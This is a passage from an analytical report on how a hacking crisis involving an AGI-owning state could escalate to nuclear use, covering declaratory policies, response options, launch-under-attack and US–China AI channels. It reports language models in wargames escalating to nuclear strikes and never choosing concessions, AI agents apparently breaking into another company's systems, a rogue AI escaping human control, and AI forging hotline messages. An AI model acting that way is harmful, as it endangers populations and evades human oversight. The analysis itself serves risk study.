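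Payne, of King's College London, ran longer games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

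There were 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation in the games it played.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

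Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. The opponent retreated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost to both other models without a deadline, but won 75 per cent of its games against them with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign just before the deadline, and an accident turned this into all-out war. Six turns earlier, it had written in its assessment that time pressure might bias it towards worst-case interpretations.

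This looks like panic but could also be a reasonable way to play the game. If losing at the deadline is final and nobody really dies, a losing player has little reason not to gamble. Payne also acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they were part of. A better test would be to run the same crisis twice, changing only the deadline.

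Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that it is a category error to treat such simulations with AI models as wargames, because wargames are meant to study human judgement. They think the models escalate partly because the classic writing on nuclear strategy has much more about threats and resolve than about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and most of officials' private doubts never reach the training data. They do think AI can help people design wargames and analyse the results.

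Panda and Reddie say that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. This is compatible with the lower figures in the table, because a game counts even if only one side used them. However, there were few games, and newer models may behave differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026, extends this kind of testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

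The criticism is right about human leaders, but the results are still relevant to AI advice. A model trained mainly on writing about threats may give a frightened cabinet too little advice about concessions. Its advice may also be more aggressive if an official says the cabinet must act by midnight, even if that deadline is only a guess. And if the state's systems have been hacked, the intruder may have altered the model or be reading the questions.

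## What a nuclear response could achieve, and what it could not undo

A nuclear strike probably could not destroy an AGI that its owner had copied to enough places. It could slow the AGI down, punish the state that owns it, or show that the hacked state can still retaliate, but the hacking state might respond to any of these with its own nuclear weapons. Official documents describe when governments claim the right to use nuclear weapons after an attack on their command systems. Predictions of what the weapons would achieve against a state with AGI rest mostly on reasoning, with some evidence from nuclear tests and past alerts.

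### What nuclear-armed states say

Russia's policy is the most explicit. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the current text, which President Putin approved on 19 November 2024, lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. One closely fits a hack of NC3, because it covers an adversary's actions against elements of "critically important state or military infrastructure" whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces".

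The condition covers any means of attack, including hacking, though it doesn't mention hacking by name. It requires only that the adversary's actions affect the infrastructure, so it is unclear whether a program the adversary has placed on a launch-order server but not used would count. If the condition is met, the president may order nuclear use but doesn't have to.

The other four conditions are a nuclear, chemical or biological attack; a conventional attack that critically threatens Russia or Belarus; "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking; and "reliable data" that a mass of aircraft, drones and cruise missiles is attacking. A government whose sensors had been hacked would struggle to tell which of its data were reliable.

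The 2020 version, which the American research organisation CNA translated as *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), had nearly the same condition about disrupting a nuclear response. It referred to critical "objects", while the 2024 text refers to elements of infrastructure, which might extend the condition from a whole command post to one server inside it. But the two English texts have different translators, so the difference may come only from the translation. The condition for conventional attack changed more clearly, from one that put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy to one that poses only a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity. Neither version lists hacking or AI among the military dangers that nuclear deterrence is meant to counter.

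The 2024 text still appears to be in force. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said on 1 October 2026 that Russia would not use nuclear weapons against European states because its military doctrine did not allow it, according to Vedomosti's *Китай счел нереалистичным требование США по ядерному разоружению* (2026).

Under the first Trump administration, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilians or infrastructure, and attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". Journalists took this to cover a debilitating cyberattack. American policy became less specific in 2022.

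The Biden administration kept the phrase "extreme circumstances" in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) but dropped the examples. It referred instead to a "narrow range of contingencies" in which nuclear weapons might deter attacks with strategic effect. It considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first but decided the risk was too great, partly because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage.

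The second Trump administration seems to prefer the 2018 wording. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he planned no formal posture review and thought the earlier declaratory policy "very good" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). The Pentagon began a less formal strategy review instead. In August Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, confirmed that declaratory policy would not change (Liang, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, 2026). In late November two senators were still asking for a classified briefing on the review (Defense Daily, *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*).

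In both its 2018 and 2022 reviews, the United States promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That promise could cover a hacking state that has AGI but no nuclear weapons. In 2018 the Pentagon reserved the right to adjust the promise as the technology of non-nuclear strategic attack evolved, and an AGI that could disable nuclear command systems would be an obvious reason to do so. The 2022 review repeats the promise without the reservation.

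China promises not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a United Nations committee on 16 October 2026 that this policy had not changed and would not, according to Xinhua's *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* (2026). The government also reaffirmed it in a white paper in November 2025. Taken literally, the pledge rules out a nuclear response to any hack, including one that disabled China's launch orders. But such a hack would threaten the whole policy, which depends entirely on China being able to retaliate. The Pentagon thought in 2022 that China's growing arsenal might let it adopt limited first use, and no outsider can check what Chinese leaders would do if they thought they were about to lose their weapons.

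### What vagueness does in a hacking crisis

American and Russian officials are deliberately vague about using nuclear weapons. The 2018 American review retains "some ambiguity" about what would lead to a nuclear response. Russia's policy includes the principle of keeping adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use. Li argued that openness about intentions matters most, but his government has said little about why its arsenal is growing.

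The usual argument for a vague nuclear threat is that an attacker who can't tell which attacks would trigger a response will avoid any that might. If Washington threatened a nuclear response only to attacks on launch orders, a rival might feel free to hack the radars. A vague threat also lets a president choose not to act without breaking a promise.

Both advantages depend on someone in the hacking state thinking about the line before each intrusion. Officials may not have done so before entering a shared satellite network, for example. In its 2022 review, the Pentagon worried that the United States might unknowingly cross a "misunderstood or ambiguous threshold". AGI would increase that danger, because it could enter far more systems than officials could review one by one. In the company variant, nobody in the rival's government would have considered the threat.

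Vague wording also gives the hacked state's leaders little guidance. Ministers can't tell from the phrase "extreme circumstances" whether ten infected servers would qualify, so those who want to strike and those who want to wait can both cite the text as authority.

### Alert and dispersal

The mildest nuclear step is to raise the readiness of nuclear forces and spread them out, by sending more submarines to sea and moving bombers and mobile missiles away from their bases. Leaders who fear losing their weapons have a reason to hurry, and this step eases that fear by making the weapons harder to destroy. It also warns the rival to stop, but it does not affect the AGI itself.

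Such warnings sometimes work. Early in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Putin put Russian nuclear forces on a "special combat duty regime", which most observers took as a warning to NATO not to intervene. *Introduction*, which opens a Texas National Security Review roundtable on emerging technologies, cites the political scientist Janice Stein's argument that by playing on fears of nuclear escalation, Putin led the Biden administration to state more clearly what it would not supply, although American help continued. Other alerts have achieved little. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces, probably to frighten Moscow into helping end the Vietnam War, but Soviet policy did not noticeably change.

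NATO could show that it was staying out of Ukraine, but a hacking state would find it much harder to show that it had left a network. Dispersing forces may also fail to protect them if the orders pass through hacked systems, because the intruder could learn where the forces are going.

The most likely reply is a matching alert, and forces on alert are more prone to accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, a bear triggered an intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread to other bases, and the wrong alarm sounded at Volk airfield in Wisconsin, signalling that war had begun. An officer recognised the mistake before nuclear-armed fighters took off.

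### A demonstration shot

A state might detonate one nuclear weapon over empty ocean or its own territory to show that it was willing to go further. In this crisis, the explosion would also prove that a launch order could still get through, though only for that weapon on that day. An intruder watching the network would see how a real order travels.

Governments have considered using a nuclear explosion as a warning before. In June 1945 a panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the American government that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war with Japan. In November 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, told senators that NATO had a contingency plan for a demonstration shot. The next day the Secretary of Defense said he knew of no such plan. French doctrine has long allowed for a single nuclear warning strike, which would not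 be repeated, before a much larger attack.

The demonstration would fail if the rival could not meet the demand behind it, such as proving that it had deleted its AGI. If the weapon travelled by missile, the rival's officers would see the launch and need some minutes to work out where it was heading. The rival might reply with a demonstration of its own, or decide that a larger strike was coming and attack first. Even an explosion over empty ocean would fall under the Pentagon's 2022 warning that any nuclear use by an adversary, whatever its location or size, would change the nature of a conflict and could lead to uncontrolled escalation.

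### A high-altitude burst

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a huge area without blast or fire on the ground. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, causing them to emit a very short, intense radio pulse. A slower effect, lasting minutes, drives currents through long power lines and can damage transformers.

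The short pulse travels in straight lines, so it reaches only places in sight of the explosion. If R is the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometres) and h is the height of the burst, the distance it reaches along the ground is

R · arccos(R / (R + h))

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon detonated at a height of 400 kilometres reaches about 2,200 kilometres in every direction, although it is much weaker in some places than in others.

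The best-known evidence is Starfish Prime, an American test at about that height over the Pacific in July 1962. It knocked out roughly 300 street lamps in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and the radiation it left in orbit ruined several satellites over the following months. Most of Hawaii's lights stayed on, but modern electronics are more easily damaged and power grids are larger. Experts still disagree about the effect on a modern country. A commission set up by Congress warned of blackouts lasting months or longer, while the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, concluded in 2019 that a burst could black out a region but probably not the whole United States.

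The purpose of a nuclear response against a state with AGI would be to shut down its data centres and the power they use. In a 2025 study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer of RAND examined high-altitude nuclear bursts, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI deployed against the rogue one. He doubted that any of them would work reliably, and all could do great harm. Governments might agree on a response in his scenario because the AI has escaped human control, but in this crisis a nuclear-armed government owns the AGI and would see the burst as an attack.

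The pulse would also miss copies of the AGI beyond the burst's horizon, and it might spare computers in shielded or underground rooms. A copy on an unplugged drive would probably survive. Ordinary people would lose power, water and hospital care, and the hacked state could lose satellites it needed to watch for retaliation. The United States has protected important parts of its NC3 against such pulses, so its leaders could still respond to an attack. They might well take the burst for the start of a larger attack, since war planners have long expected a major nuclear attack to begin with such a pulse.

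### Strikes on data centres and power

Large data centres are soft targets, and conventional missiles could wreck them. A hacked state might use nuclear weapons because it had too few conventional missiles that could reach the other side of the world, or too little time to launch them in waves.

An AI model is hard to destroy with a nuclear strike because it is a file. One with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up four terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An AGI might be much larger and still be easy to hide. Running one copy might take only a few racks of chips, while running millions would take many large data centres.

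A strike could reduce the number of copies without eliminating the AGI. Suppose the AGI runs in 50 equally large data centres and an attack has a 98 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. On average the attack destroys 98 per cent of the computing power, but the chance that it destroys all 50 centres is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, even if nobody has hidden a spare copy. Destroying most of the computing power might give leaders months or years if they fear what millions of copies could do. It would not help against programs that a single copy has already planted in their command network, because those are in their own computers. A strike also can't erase what the rival's engineers have learned about building AGI.

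Hitting power stations instead would spread the damage further, including to homes, most of which lack the generators that data centres often have. In 2018 the Pentagon gave attacks on civilian infrastructure as one example of what might justify an American nuclear response, and nuclear explosions at power stations would be a far more severe attack.

The location of American data centres could make the reply to a nuclear strike on them much worse. Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and much of it is less than 50 kilometres from the White House and the Pentagon. If nuclear missiles were heading there, American officers could not tell whether the target was the data centres or the country's leadership.

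### Attacks on nuclear forces and on cities

An attack on the rival's nuclear forces is meant to limit retaliation, not to stop the AGI, and some of the rival's weapons would almost certainly survive it.

China has too few warheads to disarm the United States. UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420. Planners often assume that destroying a missile silo takes two warheads, so destroying the 400 American silo missiles would take 800, more than China has. American submarines would still be at sea. Russia has enough warheads to try, but it would also fail because of the submarines. Until February 2026 the New START treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. If an attack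 destroyed 95 per cent of an arsenal that size, nearly 80 warheads would remain.

American officials seem to be losing confidence in this kind of attack. Liang cites an NBC News report that the 2026 review would give less weight to damage limitation, the aim of reducing the enemy's retaliation. Colby said that since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, neither can "absolutely dominate". Some Republicans in Congress want a larger strategic force, so the change may not last.

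An attack on cities would have even less to do with the AGI. It would kill millions of people who have no role in the AGI and some of those who build and run it. Threatening a rival's cities can deter it because it wants to protect them. Once they have been attacked, the rival has little reason to hold back, and its surviving submarines can destroy the hacked state's cities in return.

The harm might spread beyond the two countries. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in a 2022 *Nature Food* study that soot from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Other researchers dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In a 2018 study of a smaller war between India and Pakistan, scientists at Los Alamos found far less cooling than Robock's group had.

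### Which steps leaders can take back

The options differ greatly in how far leaders can reverse them.

| Step | Can leaders take it back? | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and dispersal | Yes, usually within days | The rival's own alert, and whatever the intruder learned by watching |
| Bombers in the air | Yes, until they release their weapons, if the recall order arrives | The rival's reaction to their take-off |
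| Demonstration shot | No | An end to non-use since 1945 |
| High-altitude burst | No | Damaged grids and satellites, including other countries' |
| Strikes on the ground with ballistic missiles | No, from the moment of launch | Deaths, fallout and the rival's surviving weapons |

Bombers are the only means of nuclear attack in the table that leaders can send towards a target and still call back, but a recall order needs a working link. In the Cold War, American bombers could fly to a set point, where they would turn back unless they received a coded order to continue. A hacker who cut communications before that order arrived would have made them turn back. Once crews have received the order to attack, they carry on unless a genuine recall reaches them, so a hacker who cut communications then would prevent leaders from calling them back.

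Even bombers that turn back can provoke a response. Under Russia's policy, a mass take-off of enemy aircraft can justify nuclear use once reliable data show them crossing Russia's border. Leaders who wanted to be able to recall their bombers would have to turn them round well before the border and hope that the other side's radars showed the turn.

Cancelling an alert can also cause trouble. The hacking state may be reading the orders that send the hacked state's submarines back to port. Because the hacked state knows this, the orders could be a trick. Suspicious officers in the hacking state might keep their own forces ready, which would look threatening to the government that had just stood down.

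### Skipping the expected steps

Listing the options from mild to severe suggests that leaders would try them in that order. The American strategist Herman Kahn made this idea famous in the 1960s with an escalation ladder of 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. Rebecca Hersman's *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) argues that the ladder depends on doubtful assumptions, namely that each side will respond in proportion and that both agree on which acts are more serious.

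In what Hersman calls wormhole escalation, rivals pass suddenly from hostile acts below the level of armed conflict, such as hacking and disinformation, to a nuclear crisis. They may do this without meaning to, and without fighting a conventional war first.

She describes three ways this could happen. Disinformation could push leaders into hasty action because they or their public believe it. An attack on shared warning or communications systems could look like an attack on the nuclear forces. And a regional nuclear power could bring on a crisis the larger powers had not expected. She also suggests that as states compete harder through hacking and propaganda, the risk of a nuclear crisis may rise even while the risk of conventional war between them falls.

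A crisis over AGI and hacked systems would be an almost pure case of two governments being at different points on the escalation ladder. The hacking state may think it is doing ordinary spying. Once the hacked state discovers the intrusion, its leaders may be discussing nuclear weapons even though nobody has fired a shot, and the hacking state might not know there is a crisis.

Using the same systems for conventional surveillance and nuclear warning makes the jump more likely. Hersman notes that hypersonic gliders and long-range cruise missiles can evade traditional early-warning systems, so the United States may come to rely on conventional surveillance for nuclear warning. An intruder could then hack what looked like an ordinary surveillance network, and the victim could think the intruder was blinding it before a nuclear strike.

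Hersman's main example of a crisis full of disinformation ended without nuclear use. In February 2019 a bombing in Kashmir killed 40 Indian paramilitaries, and India and Pakistan then bombed each other's territory. False stories spread widely, and the two sides disagreed about whether India had shot down a Pakistani F-16. Both claimed success, which made it easier for them to stop. She thinks such an outcome may only buy time before a worse crisis. The crisis also shows that confusion can help leaders back down, at least when the dispute is over a limited raid that each side can call a victory.

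The wormhole is a metaphor rather than a tested theory, and Kahn himself recognised that states could skip rungs. But leaders who count on having several mild steps left before nuclear use may find that the other side doesn't see those steps as mild.

### Whether a nuclear exchange would stay limited

No two states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so nobody knows whether they could stop after a few. The only nuclear attacks in war, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, were against a country that had no nuclear weapons.

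American governments have wanted limited options for more than six decades. In 2018 the Pentagon argued only that a small strike might restore deterrence in some cases and reduce the damage. It also linked limited options to this kind of crisis by saying that the president needed them to deter Russian strategic attacks, which could now include attacks on American NC3.

Colby has made a stronger case for them. He wants limited options that are "rationally employable" and have a chance of controlling escalation, because a president would probably refuse to order a much larger strike. In August 2026 he said he was less afraid of a mass attack on the United States than of a regional war that involves local nuclear use and then escalates (Breaking Defense, 2026). A 2022 report he co-wrote recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on China's defence industry as well as its troops. Chinese leaders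 might not regard strikes on their factories or on data centres as limited. Correll argues that having more tactical weapons would make rivals less likely to use theirs.

American officials reject the same argument when they think Russia is making it. In 2018 the Pentagon said Moscow was mistaken to expect that limited nuclear first use would make NATO give in. The Pentagon may be right, but a rival could say the same about Washington. If each side thinks that its own small strike will end the fighting and that the other's must be answered, the exchange will continue.

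The best argument that a nuclear war could stay limited is that both governments would have overwhelming reasons to stop. They might also see an obvious place to stop, such as between attacks on ships at sea and attacks on each other's homeland. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball gave the main technical reason for doubt in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981). Leaders can limit a nuclear war only if they can see what the enemy has hit, control their own forces and talk to the other side. Ball expected command systems to break down too early in a war for leaders to keep doing any of these. In a crisis over hacked systems, leaders would have begun to doubt their command systems before the first nuclear explosion.

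Many limited wars end when one side gives up territory or an objective that both can see, but here the hacked state wants to be safe from an AGI. A small strike would probably leave the AGI running. The hacked state would then have the same reason to strike as before, and the hacking state would have a reason to use the AGI to prevent another strike. The two governments could still agree to stop out of fear, but they would have to resolve the distrust that they had failed to resolve before the nuclear strike.

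## Ways to give leaders more time and better information

Most of the measures that could slow this crisis have to be in place before anyone discovers an intrusion, because a government can't build a submarine or agree on secret codes with a rival overnight. Nobody has tried any of them against a state with AGI. The evidence that they might work comes from older hotlines, an earlier promise about hacking, Cold War arms control and an attack on a power grid.

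### Keeping intruders out of nuclear command

Nuclear-armed states could promise not to hack each other's NC3. This would at least give their own hackers a clear rule. An agency that might otherwise hack a rival's warning network out of habit would first need permission from someone who had thought about the consequences.

Nobody could verify the promise. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they would have to search an entire launch system to confirm that it contained no hostile software, and no government would let a rival do that. Each state would have to search its own networks and otherwise take its rival's word. Lindsay raises this objection to arms control for hacking in general. A broken promise could also make the crisis worse, because a state that might have dismissed an intrusion as ordinary spying would find that harder if the intruder had promised to stay out.

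The closest test of a promise not to hack NC3 came in September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, although the fall had begun in 2014, before the promise. In November 2018 a senior official at America's National Security Agency said China was breaking the promise. A promise about NC3 might last longer because both sides would have more to fear from a mistake there, but each would find it harder to tell whether the other was keeping its word.

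A state could also give its nuclear forces their own networks, to reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. The United States is starting to do this with satellites. It plans to replace the shared AEHF satellites with separate nuclear and tactical ones, and in July 2025 the Space Force gave Boeing a contract worth about $2.8 billion for the first of the nuclear satellites. Separate networks are expensive, and Schneider objects that an attacker would know which one to hit. The case for them is still theoretical, because there are no crises in which to compare shared and separate networks.

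### Forces and orders that survive a hack

Leaders have less reason to fear a disarming strike if their weapons are hard to destroy. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon thinks states can achieve this and sees little else they can do about the fear. No state has ever attempted a disarming strike on a nuclear-armed rival. That is consistent with survivable forces deterring such strikes, though there are many other possible reasons. The drawback is that these forces can take years to build. The US Navy ordered the first of its new missile submarines in 2020 and does not expect it before 2028.

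Surviving weapons also need orders. Suppose an intruder has a 30 per cent chance of blocking each of three communication channels. If the channels are independent, the chance that all three are blocked is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that a shared flaw stops them all, the chance of failure rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027, or about 12 per cent. Adding a fourth channel of the same kind would lower that only to about 11 per cent. Adding one that shared nothing with the others, such as a courier with written orders, would lower it to under 4 per cent, even if that channel also had a 30 per cent chance of failing.

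Every extra channel also gives an attacker another way to send a forged order. Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. If each order needed a six-digit code from the table, a forger without the table would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it on each attempt. An AGI can't guess random digits any better than a person, but it could bribe or trick someone into photographing the table.

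Some back-ups have passed tests. In a planned peacetime test in November 2024, an American aircrew launched an unarmed Minuteman III missile from California using the airborne system that would take over if the underground launch centres failed. But most back-ups carry little information. The radio signals that reach a submerged submarine can carry only short messages, and the crew can't easily reply without risking detection.

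Crews can also rehearse working with hacked systems. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours, largely by closing breakers by hand at substations. This is good evidence that a manual fallback can work if people know how to use it. Military rehearsals carry more risk. In November 1983 a NATO exercise called Able Archer practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went on alert, though historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. An intruder watching a rehearsal would also learn how the fallback worked.

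### Ending reliance on launch under attack

A state that gave up launch under attack would not have to decide anything before the missiles landed. The United States officially says it has moved partway toward giving it up. In 2013, President Obama directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack, and according to the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States kept the ability but did not rely on it. Since the option remains, officers would still present it to the president within minutes of a warning.

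The United States would risk losing its 400 silo missiles by waiting. Each carried one warhead while New START was in force. Independent analysts estimate that an American missile submarine usually carries about 90 warheads, so eight submarines at sea would still have about 720. Waiting would be harder for Russia, which depends more on land-based missiles, and for China, which is preparing to launch on warning, according to the Pentagon.

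The main argument for keeping the option, made by Chambers and colleagues, is that it discourages a surprise attack on the silos. Defenders of the present system also object to going further by making missiles physically slower to launch, for example by storing the warheads separately. They argue that in a crisis both sides might race to put the warheads back on the missiles, and whichever finished first would have a reason to strike.

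Hacking adds a better argument for launching early, because a state that waits relies on sending an order after the attack through communications it believes a rival has entered. But the rival may also have entered the sensors that an early launch relies on. A delayed order can still reach a submarine days later, whereas nobody can recall a missile fired on a false alarm. A state with submarines at sea therefore risks less by waiting. The choice is much closer for a state that has none.

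As a compromise, a government could keep the ability to launch early but rule out using it while investigators are searching its warning sensors for an intruder. If it announced this rule, an attacker could prevent an early launch by letting the government find malware in a radar, but keeping the rule secret would do nothing to calm the rival.

The best historical evidence on taking weapons off alert comes from autumn 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took bombers and 450 missiles off alert and Mikhail Gorbachev responded by doing the same with about 500 missiles. Neither side tried to exploit the change, but the Cold War was ending, so this shows little about how they would act in a crisis.

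AI might also give leaders a little more time without any change in policy. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who oversaw arms control at the White House under President Biden, suggests that AI could detect an attack and combine the evidence faster than people can. He thinks even a few extra minutes would matter a lot. If the system had been hacked, though, the officers would first have to make sure nobody had tampered with the AI.

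### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary. The Chinese summary included the same sentence. Vaddi considers this a win by the standards of arms control with China, but he wouldn't call it an agreement.

The shared sentence is narrower than the United States' 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. The word "informing" matters in a hacking crisis because a president who decides personally can still be acting on false data. Chris McGuire, who worked on the American policy, told ChinaTalk that people often misremember it as a ban on AI anywhere in NC3, which he thinks would be a serious mistake because AI will improve early warning. Outsiders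 can't check whether either country is keeping its word, since both keep their military uses of AI secret. The statement also doesn't prevent a frightened human from ordering a launch, which is the main danger here.

On 25 September 2026, at the end of a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. The Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to the channel and a "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "SI" instead of "AI". China said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

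The disagreement about names is harmless, but having trade negotiators lead the dialogue is a problem. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a first session during trade talks. Neither commands nuclear forces. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

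By mid-November, Bessent had said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its AI models. But nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

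VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. The Chinese foreign ministry said AI should remain under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. There appears to be no public report of either government using the incident channel, so nobody can yet say whether it works.

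### Disclosure when a company's agents break in

The channel would be most useful in the company variant, where the rival's government ordered nothing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in the other country would be a likely reason for a warning. He said both governments would first need to require AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree how serious an incident must be before one told the other.

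A government can't warn the victim about an intrusion that the AI company hasn't noticed. OpenAI, for example, took more than a week to find out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Companies also have reasons to delay reporting an intrusion, such as the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. A warning that arrives after the victim has found the intrusion will look like an excuse.

A 1971 treaty suggests how a hacked state could start talking to the other side. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems if this could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States has no equivalent agreement with China. A hacked state would be reluctant to send such a notice, because describing the interference would show the intruder which parts had gone undetected.

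Washington and Moscow also set up a channel for cyber incidents in 2013. The Obama administration used it on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. American officials saw no attack on the vote count, but they can't show that the warning was the reason.

### Whether a leader would trust the hotline

Hotlines between leaders have helped at least once. In October 1962 some messages between Moscow and Washington took many hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the following year. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967 President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft in the Mediterranean were going to help a damaged American ship, a move Soviet leaders might have taken for an attack. But a hotline doesn't help if one side refuses to talk, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he declined a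 call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

A leader who has just learned that the rival is inside government networks may wonder whether the hotline is safe. The rival already receives the hotline messages and can lie in its own, so it doesn't need to break into the line. But third countries have a reason to forge messages, as do officials on either side who want a war. An AI system outside its government's control might also forge them. A phone call alone would be weak evidence that a message is real, since AI can imitate voices.

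The 1963 link was well defended against forgery because it carried text, encrypted with random key tapes that each government delivered through its embassy in the other capital. Leaders could add printed codes of the kind Fearon suggests for launch orders, or send an ambassador in person. On 27 October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador privately, which helped to end the Cuban missile crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) discusses the new channel. It was written by staff at the Institute for Security and Technology, whose CATALINK project aims to build a crisis communications system that would be hard to disrupt.

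None of this helps a leader judge whether an authentic message is true. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either country would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. A message would be more convincing if the hacked state could check part of it. For example, the hacking state could identify five servers it had entered and explain how to remove its software. Engineers could confirm this within hours, but not that the hacking state had entered only those five. A leader would probably be right to trust the hotline for facts that can be checked this way, but to distrust promises.

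### Mueller's three strategies

A state with AGI can also try to stop its rival from attacking. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three strategies for averting preventive attacks on AI projects: denial, punishment and reassurance. He considers every kind of attack, from sabotage to missile strikes.

Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed, for example by defending or hiding data centres, or by spreading the work over many sites. It doesn't depend on anyone believing a threat. However, the defender has to pay in advance and protect everything, while the attacker can look for the weakest point. Denial also fails against attacks that cost almost nothing, because even a tiny chance of success makes them worthwhile. In this crisis, denial could also provoke an attack, because if the hacking state starts moving its AGI into bunkers, the hacked state may conclude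 that it must attack before the move is finished.

Punishment means threatening retaliation. The United States and China already have the weapons for it, so it requires little new spending, and the threat is credible against a large attack. It is less credible against small or deniable attacks, because the victim may not know whom to punish and few people would believe a threat to answer minor sabotage with nuclear weapons. Red lines can make a threat clearer, but they also show the attacker how far it can safely go. A state considering a nuclear strike already faces close to the maximum threat of retaliation, so the hacking state could add little to it.

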